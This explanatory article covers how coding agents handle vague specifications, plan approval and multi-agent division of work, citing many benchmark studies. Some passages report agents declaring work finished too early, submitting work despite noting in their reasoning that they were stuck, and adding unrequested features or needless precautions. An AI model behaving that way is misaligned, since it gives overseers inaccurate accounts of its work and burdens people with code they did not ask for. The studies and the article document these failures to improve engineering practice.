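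Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and their tasks were vague from the start. HiL-Bench, from April 2026, uses gaps that an agent often finds only after it has started work, such as a missing rule for what a program should do with input it can't read. Trinh and colleagues put three to five such gaps in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. When given all the information, four leading models solved 67% to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 1.3% to 9.4%.

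The fall is so steep partly because an agent that missed one gap failed the whole task, and because the team chose gaps that a lucky guess was unlikely to fill. Gaps in real specs usually do less harm. The more useful result is that the models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the programming tasks. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

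On a second set of tasks, involving database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. So if an agent reads a spec beforehand and reports no questions, that is weak evidence that the spec is complete.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests nine newer models on 100 tasks built from paid software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job was worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, may question a simulated client, and then has to build the software without further help. The team tested two of the models under three conditions.

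| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For both models, missing information caused far more failures than difficulty with the coding. Asking questions recovered a little over half of what was lost. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. But the instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these results do not show how often they would have asked unprompted.

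The newest models seem to be better at asking questions. Scale Labs' current HiL-Bench ranking lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. In April, the best scores in either half of the benchmark were 57.5% for question quality and 39.3% for tasks solved, so the leaders have improved whether the ranking measures question quality or tasks solved.

However, in tests that *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) reports, Claude Code and Cursor's agent typically used all the questions they had but did not necessarily produce better specs. Gemini CLI stopped asking early, even when instructed to continue until it was confident. The post also promotes its writers' own agent, which asks fewer questions.

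None of these experiments covers the newest models on an ordinary overnight run, when nobody is awake to answer questions and asking one stops the work. The shop's sixth agent may have made the best decision of the six when it halted at two in the morning over refunded orders, even though it looked like the one that had failed.

### What happens over repeated changes

The notification service caused a lot of extra work only after other features relied on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of build-up by making agents extend their own code. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total, and the agent doesn't know at one stage what the next will require. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, and at the second stage the tool must handle two more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the first version then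 has to remove them.

No agent passed every stage of any problem, and the best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. A second measure, "erosion", is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions, meaning those with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which scores 160, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, which score 20 apiece. Its erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%.

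That is close to the agents' average of 68%. A set of 473 human-maintained Python projects averaged 34%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents started from nothing, worked without a reviewer and added a whole feature at each stage, whereas a commit in a human project may change a few lines. But these differences are unlikely to fully explain why the agents' average was twice as high.

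Telling the agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code made their initial code cleaner, but in most cases the code still decayed later. The instruction also reduced the share of stages GPT 5.5 passed, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Untidy code may matter less to the next agent than to people. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared agents that continued from earlier agents' changes with agents that continued from developers' changes. Where the agent-written code still passed all the earlier tests, the next agent succeeded 56.6% of the time, versus 54.3% when it started from developers' code, a difference that could be chance. But in 68% of cases the agent-written code failed some earlier tests. The next agent rarely repaired those failures, and they also made its new task harder.

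The notification service passes its tests, so later agents might work with it well. But people would have to review it, keep it running and explain the preferences page to customers.

### Whether the model's habits are more to blame

Alternatively, the model may have added the notification service because it tends to add things whatever the spec contains, in which case a better sentence in the spec would have changed little. Doernenburg gave his agent working code to imitate, but at one point it still tried to add an unnecessary cache (a store of saved results) and could not explain why.

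*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest effort setting and 65.8% at its highest. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), GPT-5.5 likewise kept reworking a small Java program at every effort level instead of stopping.

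The wording of the task made a large difference, even though this behavior looks like habit. When told directly to edit the code, GPT-5.4 mini left it unchanged in only 36.5% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and do nothing if it was gone, the model left the code unchanged in 88.5%. But this second instruction backfired on bugs that an earlier patch had failed to fix properly. The model changed the code in just 6.4% of those cases, although all of them still needed work.

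*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the two explanations because the tasks in each of its 200 pairs differ only by a single fact that makes some precaution unnecessary. For example, an agent doesn't need to back up a file if it can regenerate it. In 9,600 runs across eight models, agents took the precaution 48.4% of the time without the fact, sometimes with good reason, and 24.2% of the time with it. Adding the fact halved the rate, and the models' habits are the most likely explanation for the precautions that remained.

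The models differed widely on identical tasks. With the fact present, Claude Opus 5 did unnecessary work in 58.7% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 11.2%. The kind of fact mattered too:

| What the fact establishes | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else deals with the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
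| How much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The facts in the last two rows were in the instructions, while most of those in the first two were somewhere in the codebase. So where the agents found a fact may have mattered more than what kind of fact it was. If so, the engineer at the shop could rely much less on the agent noticing an existing email function than on a sentence telling the agent to use it.

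Tests would not have revealed the problem, as 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary work passed them. But in a blind comparison of successful runs, developers would have accepted only 38% of those with unnecessary work as they stood, compared with 78% of the others.

Coding agents do add unneeded code, but on well-described tasks they may do so no more than people do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. The study removed each block of code in turn and counted it as unneeded if the tests still passed. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. On larger feature tasks, both figures were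 around 20%, and the models that solved more of those tasks also left more unneeded code.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu work at Microsoft, which owns the coding agent they used. Their comparison also depends on how they define "unneeded". A stricter check on the smaller tasks put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind the developers. Nearly nine in ten of the unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved, so a reviewer can't ignore them. The agents' own tests caught 73% of the bugs that the researchers planted in needed code, but only 31% of those in unneeded code.

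These tasks had good descriptions, and the unneeded code amounted to an occasional block. An agent builds an entire notification service only when the spec is as vague as "notify" and the model tends to overbuild. The engineer can fix the spec by adding "one email, using the existing order-confirmation function". She can do much less about that tendency, short of choosing a different model.

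## Writing the specification and approving the plan

The engineer at the shop knew to write "one email, using the existing order-confirmation function" only after she had seen what an agent built without that instruction. Most of the work on a spec is working out such instructions before the run, when a wrong guess can still be fixed by editing a line of text.

### Why a ticket is not enough

A human developer would have received the same request as a ticket with a title, two or three lines of explanation and perhaps a screenshot. Such a short ticket usually works because the developer keeps asking questions about it. Eisele argues in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs* that teams used to find the missing parts of a request in meetings, in code review and in what senior engineers knew.

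Li and colleagues, who built their tests from real Upwork jobs, also looked at when the human clients had told freelancers what they wanted. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest later.

Agents seem to be much worse at learning the requirements while they code than before they start. When Li and colleagues let two models ask questions throughout the work, instead of only before coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can also ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, though their evidence is indirect. Both models are very cheap, at about ten cents a task, and a stronger model might do better. Even so, the result is a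 good reason to settle the spec before the agent starts coding.

### Six steps before any code

The table shows the procedure applied to the shop's email. The "author" is whoever wants the feature and can say what it is for. This may be the engineer or a product manager.

| Step | In the shop's spec | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Customers with long order histories should not have to keep the page open while the shop prepares their file | Author |
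| Have the agent ask questions | "Should customers also get an email when the file is ready at once?" | Author answers |
| List exclusions | No text messages, preferences page or new database table | Author |
| Fix acceptance checks | A finished export sends exactly one email, and a failed export sends none | Agent may draft, author approves |
| List the remaining choices | Whether the download link expires; how the code is split into functions | Author decides the first, agent the second |
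| Approve a short plan | One page with the files to change, the order of work and the agent's assumptions | Engineer who will answer for the merge |

Stating the purpose helps the agent handle cases that nobody listed. A spec should describe what the software does, but it is less clear how much it should say about how to build it. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined specs from 266 public repositories. Most makers of spec-writing tools wanted to keep implementation details out, but 77.6% of the specs contained some. Practitioners had a good reason to include facts that the agent could not find itself, such as how an internal system reports errors. But three quarters of the specs with implementation details named things like classes, file paths or library versions, which may change the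 next time somebody tidies the code. The order-confirmation function belongs in the shop's spec because the agent might otherwise overlook it.

PFF's agents also began by interviewing people. The quality of the questions matters more than their number. *ClarEval* (2026) found agents asking "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details, or stating their own assumption instead of asking. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), extra questions often left results unchanged or made them worse. A model trained to ask only relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Someone writing a specification can similarly ask an agent to be selective, for example by requesting the three questions whose answers would change the most code. Three will not always be enough. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested typically stopped asking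 when they had full answers on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

Tickets for people seldom list exclusions, since few developers would build a preferences page unasked. For agents, such a list can make a large difference. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but never when the instructions ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. This agent respected stated limits but was much less reliable at working them out alone, so whoever writes the specification has to think of the right exclusions.

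Agents can draft acceptance checks quickly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a project at BMW in which a model turned tickets into test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners reported often saving a full day per feature. The specification's author still has to read the checks, because they can repeat the agent's misreading, as the notification service's tests did. Agarwal and colleagues advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else.

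A draft spec can contradict itself, or cover a successful export and leave out what happens when one fails. Eisele recommends asking a second agent to look for flaws in the draft, especially ways to meet every written criterion without doing what the user wanted. In Abdo and Brom's own projects, an agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects before the user approved it. On first review, the agent reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. Nobody measured how many of those defects would have caused problems, but an engineer should probably not expect a first draft to be ready.

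### A rate limiter with five tokens

Listing the remaining choices is the least familiar of these steps. Teaching slides from the University of Texas, UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, work through it for a rate limiter, a small piece of code that stops any one client from overloading a service. The slides use a common design called a token bucket. Each client has a balance of tokens, every request costs some, and the balance refills over time up to a fixed capacity:

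*balance = the smaller of capacity and (old balance + rate × seconds elapsed)*

Suppose the capacity is 5 and the rate is 1 token per second. Client A starts with 5 tokens and makes a request that uses 3, which leaves 2. Three seconds later it has 5 again. A request that uses 2 goes through and leaves 3.

The slides describe the rate limiter in a few sentences. Every client starts with a full bucket of tokens. If the bucket holds enough tokens for a request, the limiter allows the request and removes those tokens. Otherwise it refuses the request and removes none. The reply shows whether the request went through, how long to wait before retrying and how many tokens remain. This description looks complete, and it is more detailed than most tickets would be.

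Six agents built the limiter from this description, five using Anthropic's models and one using GPT-5.5. Researchers at UT Austin then ran the same 22 events through each version.

| Cost of the request | What the six versions did | What the course required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All six allowed it | Reject it as invalid |
| −1 | Five allowed it, and in four of them the balance rose above capacity | Reject it as invalid |
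| 10, with a capacity of 5 | Five told the client to retry after a limited wait | Refuse it and say that retrying will never work |

The last two rows follow from the arithmetic. Subtracting a cost of −1 from a balance of 5 leaves 6, so a client can gain tokens by making requests. For a cost of 10, the obvious code calculates that 5 tokens are missing and returns a retry time of five seconds. But the bucket never holds more than 5 tokens, so the client will get the same response every time it retries.

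Comparing several agents' versions would not have exposed every gap in the specification, because all six treated a cost of zero the same way and the course required the opposite. Their choice is defensible, since clients could use a zero-cost request to check a balance. Coding skill can't settle which is right, because that depends on what the service's owner wants to promise its clients.

Before any editing, the engineer has the agent read the limiter, the code that calls it and the existing tests. The agent then lists every kind of input, normal or not, with the possible outcomes and the risk to callers, and marks each choice for approval. In the slides, a person settles three of these choices:

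- Code that calls the limiter must reject a cost of zero or less before the request gets that far.
- If the cost exceeds the capacity, the limiter answers "never retry", and the scheduler must not put the request back in its queue.
- If two requests arrive at the same instant, the limiter handles them in the order of the calls.

A person has to answer these questions because other software will depend on the answers. Once a scheduler relies on the limiter returning a waiting time, changing that reply breaks the scheduler. The agent can choose how to store the balances or name the limiter's internal functions, because those choices don't affect other software.

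The engineer then adds the three rules to the coding instructions and asks for at least one test per rule. One test sends a request costing 6 to a limiter with a capacity of 5 and checks that the scheduler's queue stays empty. In the slides' example, the tests for all three rules pass, but the agent also reports that another file, batcher.py, still expects a waiting time. This is the only item in the report that needs the engineer's attention, and she has to decide whether to change that file or keep the old behaviour for it.

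### What approving a plan achieves

Approval is worth little if nobody reads the plan. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another would read at most one page, which is a sensible limit for a plan's length.

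Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance checks separately so that a developer can comment on each. Sixteen developers each reviewed plans for two features of a bookmark manager, one in Waypoint and the other in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help.

| Average or total | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
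|---|---|---|
| Review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Accepted requests the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Time to build | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Model cost per run | $3.29 | $4.15 |

All 32 results passed every test based on the original tickets, as did 16 runs with no plan. For clear tickets like these, the plans made no measurable difference to whether the basic feature worked. The plans did matter for requirements the developers added during review, such as a 30-day limit on keeping deleted bookmarks. The tests were also fairly easy to pass. One run under ordinary plan mode passed them all even though the agent stopped after the server code and never built the planned web and mobile screens.

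In ordinary plan mode, agents neglected seven requests, six of which concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. A plan that includes testing is therefore not good evidence that the agent will test.

The comparison covers two features, and most of the developers had five years' experience or less. The two workflows also differ in too many ways to tell which differences helped. Developers trusted the Waypoint workflow more but didn't do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan, so a clearer layout may increase developers' confidence more than their understanding.

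Felder and colleagues report that *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,991 agent runs and found that suitable plans helped agents fix bugs, while poor plans led to worse results than no plan. The agents also often departed from their plans. These plans set out a general order of work, such as reproducing a bug before patching it, rather than how to build a particular feature. Still, an engineer who approves a weak plan without reading it might have done better to let the agent work without one.

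### How much scrutiny a choice deserves

The Kiro team at AWS uses Kiro, which AWS sells, for its own work, and one engineer there may run 50 agents at a time. Approving 50 plans at 18 minutes each would take 15 hours, so the team has to decide which choices to examine that closely.

Kathy Kam, the team's engineering director, told Doerrfeld that her main advice is to plan before starting the agents. Without a plan, an agent produces something "locally optimal" that is "not great for everyone else". Her engineers spend much of their time deciding how to split the work and writing down the team's conventions. They also try to design the software so that each agent can run with as few interruptions as possible.

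Kam borrows two terms from Amazon to decide how carefully to consider a choice. A "two-way door" is a decision the team can easily reverse, and a "one-way door" is one that is very hard to undo. Kiro's Crew Apps, extensions only loosely connected to the core product, are two-way doors, and Kam wants as many of them as possible. How Kiro handles memory is a one-way door because people come to rely on it. The team takes longer over such decisions.

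Doerrfeld's interview contains no figures on how well this works, and Kam has a product to promote. But the reasoning behind it is sound, and a little arithmetic shows why. Checking a choice is worthwhile when

*chance of catching a mistake × cost of undoing it later > cost of checking now*

Suppose a careful check takes 10 minutes. If the mistake it might catch would take 15 minutes to undo, the check saves time on average only if it has better than a two-in-three chance of catching one. If the mistake would take three eight-hour days to undo, a 0.7% chance is enough.

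Practitioners often use the size of a task instead. Most of the tool users who told Agarwal and colleagues how they decided when to write a spec went by size or complexity. A smaller group of users and tool makers went by risk. Size is easier to judge but can mislead. The rate limiter is tiny, yet changing its replies could break every program that calls it. A 2,000-line report page that two colleagues view once a month can be thrown away. At the online shop, the email's wording is easy to change, but the download's column order becomes hard to change once customers' accountants have built spreadsheets around it.

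### The dispute over spec-driven development

Many engineers now call this way of working spec-driven development. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler says the definition is still unsettled, but that the core idea is to write a spec before the code and treat it as the source of truth for both people and AI. Some supporters go much further. Tessl, which makes a tool for this, considers the spec, rather than the code, the main product, and GitHub has written that "maintaining software means evolving specifications".

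In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), a model wrote a 926-word spec for a coding agent, and Claude Code built the agent from it. The new agent then built another working agent from the same spec. This shows that a short document can be enough to produce a program of this kind. But coding agents are a familiar design, and the models had probably seen many in their training. They would not have learned a particular shop's refund rules there, so a spec for that shop's software would have to include them.

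Critics see a return to waterfall planning. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes rebuilding a feature of a hobby app with GitHub's Spec Kit, which produced "a sea of markdown documents", long waits and unexpected friction. The author doubted the approach was practical.

In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, Andrew Ng argues for building first. When starting a new application, Ng would rather spend 10 minutes on a rough spec than an hour on a careful one. An agent builds a prototype in 20 minutes, and Ng examines its assumptions and then writes a better spec. Many of Ng's prototypes had confusing screens, which Ng thinks no amount of work on the first spec would have revealed. At the prototype stage, it is fine to throw away all the code and start again.

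Experiments moderately support writing a spec first. In *SpecFirst* by Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), agents had to rebuild 200 existing programs that they could run but not read. One agent explored each program and wrote a spec, then a second wrote the code. Compared with a single agent doing both jobs together, this raised the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%, depending on the model. One of the single agent's failures shows why a written record helps. The agent read a complete list of a program's functions early on, but never mentioned six groups of them again and left all six out, which made 126 tests fail. However, the spec-writing agent could get any answer by running the finished program, which a team building a new feature can't do.

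*CodeSpec* (2026), a system that turns specs into checks a machine can run, gives a better idea of the cost. On 200 feature requests, its agents passed an average of 49.9% of the tests at 16 cents a task, while a very simple agent using the same model passed 43.4% at 9 cents. But CodeSpec fully completed only 28 of the tasks, compared with 25 for the simple agent, and on a subset of 100 tasks the simple agent completed 24 and CodeSpec 17. So the specs helped the agents pass more tests, but didn't make them clearly more likely to finish a feature.

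Reports from practice are mixed too. Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specs made agents more reliable, but could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team posting on Reddit found that working from specs typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and took about twice as long. After months of this, the team could not prove the code was any better.

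The two sides are partly talking about different work. Ng's advice is for new applications whose author does not yet know what is wanted, and it works only if nobody depends on the result. For large systems, Ng also wants people to think ahead about databases, outside dependencies and the boundaries between components. A prototype is best for finding problems that people notice when they use it, such as a confusing screen. It would be a poor way to find the problems in the rate limiter, which works correctly until somebody sends a cost of −1.

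Detailed specs are worth writing when people already know the behaviour they want and a machine can test it, for instance when the shop connects to a new payment provider. They are also worth writing when several agents will build on each other's work, because the second agent will take the first one's misreading as fact. A similar problem arises when several people direct their own agents. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Diaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) observes that prompting until the result feels right can work well for a capable developer, but a team that works this way ends up with a codebase that is inconsistent in naming, structure and design. A production emergency leaves no time for even a short spec. For a small, self-contained job, Eisele recommends only a goal, some examples, exclusions and a few acceptance criteria.

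In many projects it is best to prototype first and write the spec afterwards. The shop's engineer could have an agent mock up the export page in the morning, show it to a few customers, then throw it away and write the spec that afternoon. The danger is that someone ships the prototype because it works well enough.

Specs also become less useful as agents write the code. An O'Reilly article recommends deleting the parts that only repeat what the code does and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, exclusions and safety limits. If the old build plan stays in the codebase, a later agent may try to follow both the plan and the code. For the rate limiter, the team would keep the three rules and delete the plan.

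## Dividing the work and choosing how many agents to run

One agent can easily build a rate limiter. The engineer may want several agents for a feature that would keep one busy all night, and she must then decide where to divide the work and how many agents she can keep up with.

### Cutting a feature into parts

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers return items through its website. A customer requests a return, a member of staff approves it, and the shop pays the refund. If three agents separately build the customer page, the staff page and the refund code, they need a shared definition of the return record, because all three parts use it. Without one, the staff page may mark a return as "approved" while the refund code waits for "accepted". The shop would then never pay the refund, even though each agent's tests passed and the branches merged without a conflict.

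The shared part should therefore come first. One agent defines the record, lists the allowed statuses and writes stubs, which are functions that have their final names and inputs but return made-up answers for now. The engineer checks this short piece of code closely, because everything else will rely on it, then merges it. Three agents can then build the three parts at the same time, using the stubs for anything that isn't ready. Finally, one agent replaces the last stubs and runs a test that follows a return from the customer's request to the refund.

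If the shared part takes one hour, each of the three parts two hours and the final step one hour, a single agent needs eight hours and three agents need four. As long as the middle part divides evenly:

*total time = shared part + (separate parts ÷ number of agents) + integration*

Six agents would cut the total to three hours if each part splits cleanly in two, but no number of agents could cut it below two hours.

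*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system that works this way automatically. A manager agent first draws a graph of which files depend on which others. A task is ready once everything it depends on has been merged into the main branch. Files that depend on each other in a circle go to the same agent. The manager adds stubs where the work requires them and bars the other agents from changing certain shared files. Each agent works in its own worktree, runs the tests before submitting, and resolves any conflicts between its changes and the main branch. Geng and Neubig adopted the graph because in early trials, agents that divided the work as they liked missed important parts of it.

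An engineer can do a simpler version by asking an agent to list the files each task would change. Where two lists overlap, she can move work on the shared file into the first step or give both tasks to one agent. The lists won't show every conflict, because the "approved" and "accepted" in the returns example could be in different files.

### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Cursor had to divide work among hundreds of agents when it built its browser, and Lin describes the designs that failed and the one that lasted. At first, a single agent wrote a plan and worked through it, with repeated reminders to keep going, but it lost track and often announced that it had finished. Lin then had the agent draw a dependency graph and started other agents by hand on separate parts. Together the agents got through more work, but the results were not much better, because they could not communicate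 or comment on the project as a whole.

The next design made all the agents equal. They shared a file in which each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, each agent had to lock the file before changing it, while the others waited. Agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three, or "two or three" according to Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

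Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They worked for long periods without making progress.

Cursor therefore gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, and workers did the individual tasks. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the goal had been met or another round should start. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and because the plan was fixed at the start, the system could not adjust to what the workers discovered.

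In the next version, the executor planned as it went and no longer had to wait for every worker. Lin also removed the judge to keep the system simple, having found that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. That assessment may have been too optimistic, because the executor soon began to declare the work complete too early. It also paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and failed to merge their changes properly. Lin attributes these problems to the executor having too many jobs, including exploring, planning, starting tasks, reviewing code, merging it and deciding when to stop.

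The final design separates these jobs again. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can delegate part of the goal to a subplanner, which can delegate further in the same way. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the codebase and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a handoff note covering what it did, where it departed from the plan and any remaining concerns. The planner receives the note even if it had considered its own work finished, and it can respond with new tasks.

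At one stage Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and combined all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and a single integrator, finished work piled up. Cursor removed the integrator and let the workers resolve their own conflicts.

Cursor decided to let agents commit code with small errors. When every commit had to be perfect, one typing mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Once Cursor relaxed this rule, other agents usually fixed such errors within a few commits. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant but gives no figure, and suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and fixes the remaining errors.

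In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. One machine shown during the interview had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, all concerned with CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Most commits caused no merge conflict, which Lin attributes to how the planners divided the tasks. A later run split the browser into many self-contained packages, which greatly reduced the time agents spent waiting for the code to compile and raised throughput several times over.

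The peak of about 1,000 commits an hour was probably brief. The project had nearly 30,000 commits at the time of the interview, which would have taken only about 30 hours at that rate.

Outside developers were sceptical when Cursor announced the browser. Its automatic checks on GitHub were failing, and it came without build instructions. Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog entry named after Lin's post, that he followed them and got a working browser. The pages were legible and looked mostly correct, though Google's home page had badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. The agents had switched off JavaScript because their own engine for it was unfinished.

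Critics also objected to the ready-made libraries that the agents had imported. One of them, Taffy, calculates where to place things on a page, a central part of what a browser does. One agent had also added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while other agents wrote their own. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) describes the browser as buggy and incomplete and such projects as expensive. A Cursor engineer told her he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

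Cursor's browser project shows that hundreds of agents can add to one codebase for a week without work stalling. Cursor never meant the browser for everyday use, so its faults don't show that the coordination failed. Nobody tried the project with fewer agents, so we don't know whether they would have built an equally good browser for less money.

### When two agents change the same code

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much harm poor division does. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which each agent added a feature to the same open-source library. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other. Most of the 652 pairs of features affected the same code, but a single solution could satisfy both. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the pairs, roughly half as often as one agent that built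 both features.

Messages between agents took up as much as 20% of their steps and reduced merge conflicts, but made no clear difference to success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the combined result failed.

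Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that fall may reflect extra work, if each new agent also brought a new feature that had to pass. A success rate of 68.6% for two features corresponds to about 83% for each. At that rate, three features would all pass 57% of the time and four 47% of the time. The actual results were well below this, so the extra agents probably interfered with each other.

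These models are now more than a year old, but a newer one had the same trouble. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of requests from two imaginary developers. Some pairs would change the same code in conflicting ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants an option to sort it in reverse. One line of code can do both, but two agents working separately are likely to write incompatible versions of it. Other pairs only required the agents to agree on an interface, like the record of a return at the shop.

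| Who did the work | Conflicting requests: both pass | Relative cost | Shared interface: both pass | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegated each request | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
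| Two agents at once, agreeing changes by message | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |

Having agents take turns cost about the same as having them work at the same time, and it succeeded more than three times as often on conflicting requests. When they took turns, the second agent could read what the first had written. Six combinations of other models and harnesses also did much better on these requests when the agents took turns.

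In most of the parallel agents' failures on conflicting requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. Where the agents shared an interface, just over half of the failures involved code that merged cleanly and then broke because the two sides used different names, inputs or data formats. This is the mistake in the returns example, and it is a strong argument for settling the interface first.

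When agents take turns, the second may overwrite the first one's work. This happened in 30% of handovers when the second agent could see the edit history, compared with 15% when it couldn't. It tended to treat the other agent's changes as failed attempts at its own task. An engineer who runs two agents in sequence should probably give the second one the current code and both requests, but not the history.

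The two studies show that dividing work badly leads to much worse results, and that letting the agents talk to each other only partly makes up for it. Both studies deliberately used tasks that overlap, so they don't show how often agents would clash on ordinary work.

### When more agents help

Splitting a job that one agent could do alone helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and similar amounts of computing. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while others looked for news, without waiting for each other. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an object in the game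 takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent effort discussing steps that a single agent would simply have carried out.

Fixing software bugs was closer to the second case, with teams scoring 2% to 15% worse. This evidence is weak because each score came from only 20 tasks, so one task could move it by five percentage points. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents usually stopped helping once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind that threshold explains less than half of the variation in results, so 45% is at best a rough guide.

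Building a whole program gives agents more work to divide than fixing a bug, which usually means changing a few lines. On a test in which agents write Python libraries, Geng and Neubig's CAID raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 53.1% to 59.1% by using a manager and four other agents. However, the average cost rose from $1.90 to $8.10, and the work took 26 minutes instead of 12. Weaker models sometimes gained much more. MiniMax 2.5's score on reproducing the code for research papers rose from 10.5% to 36.1%.

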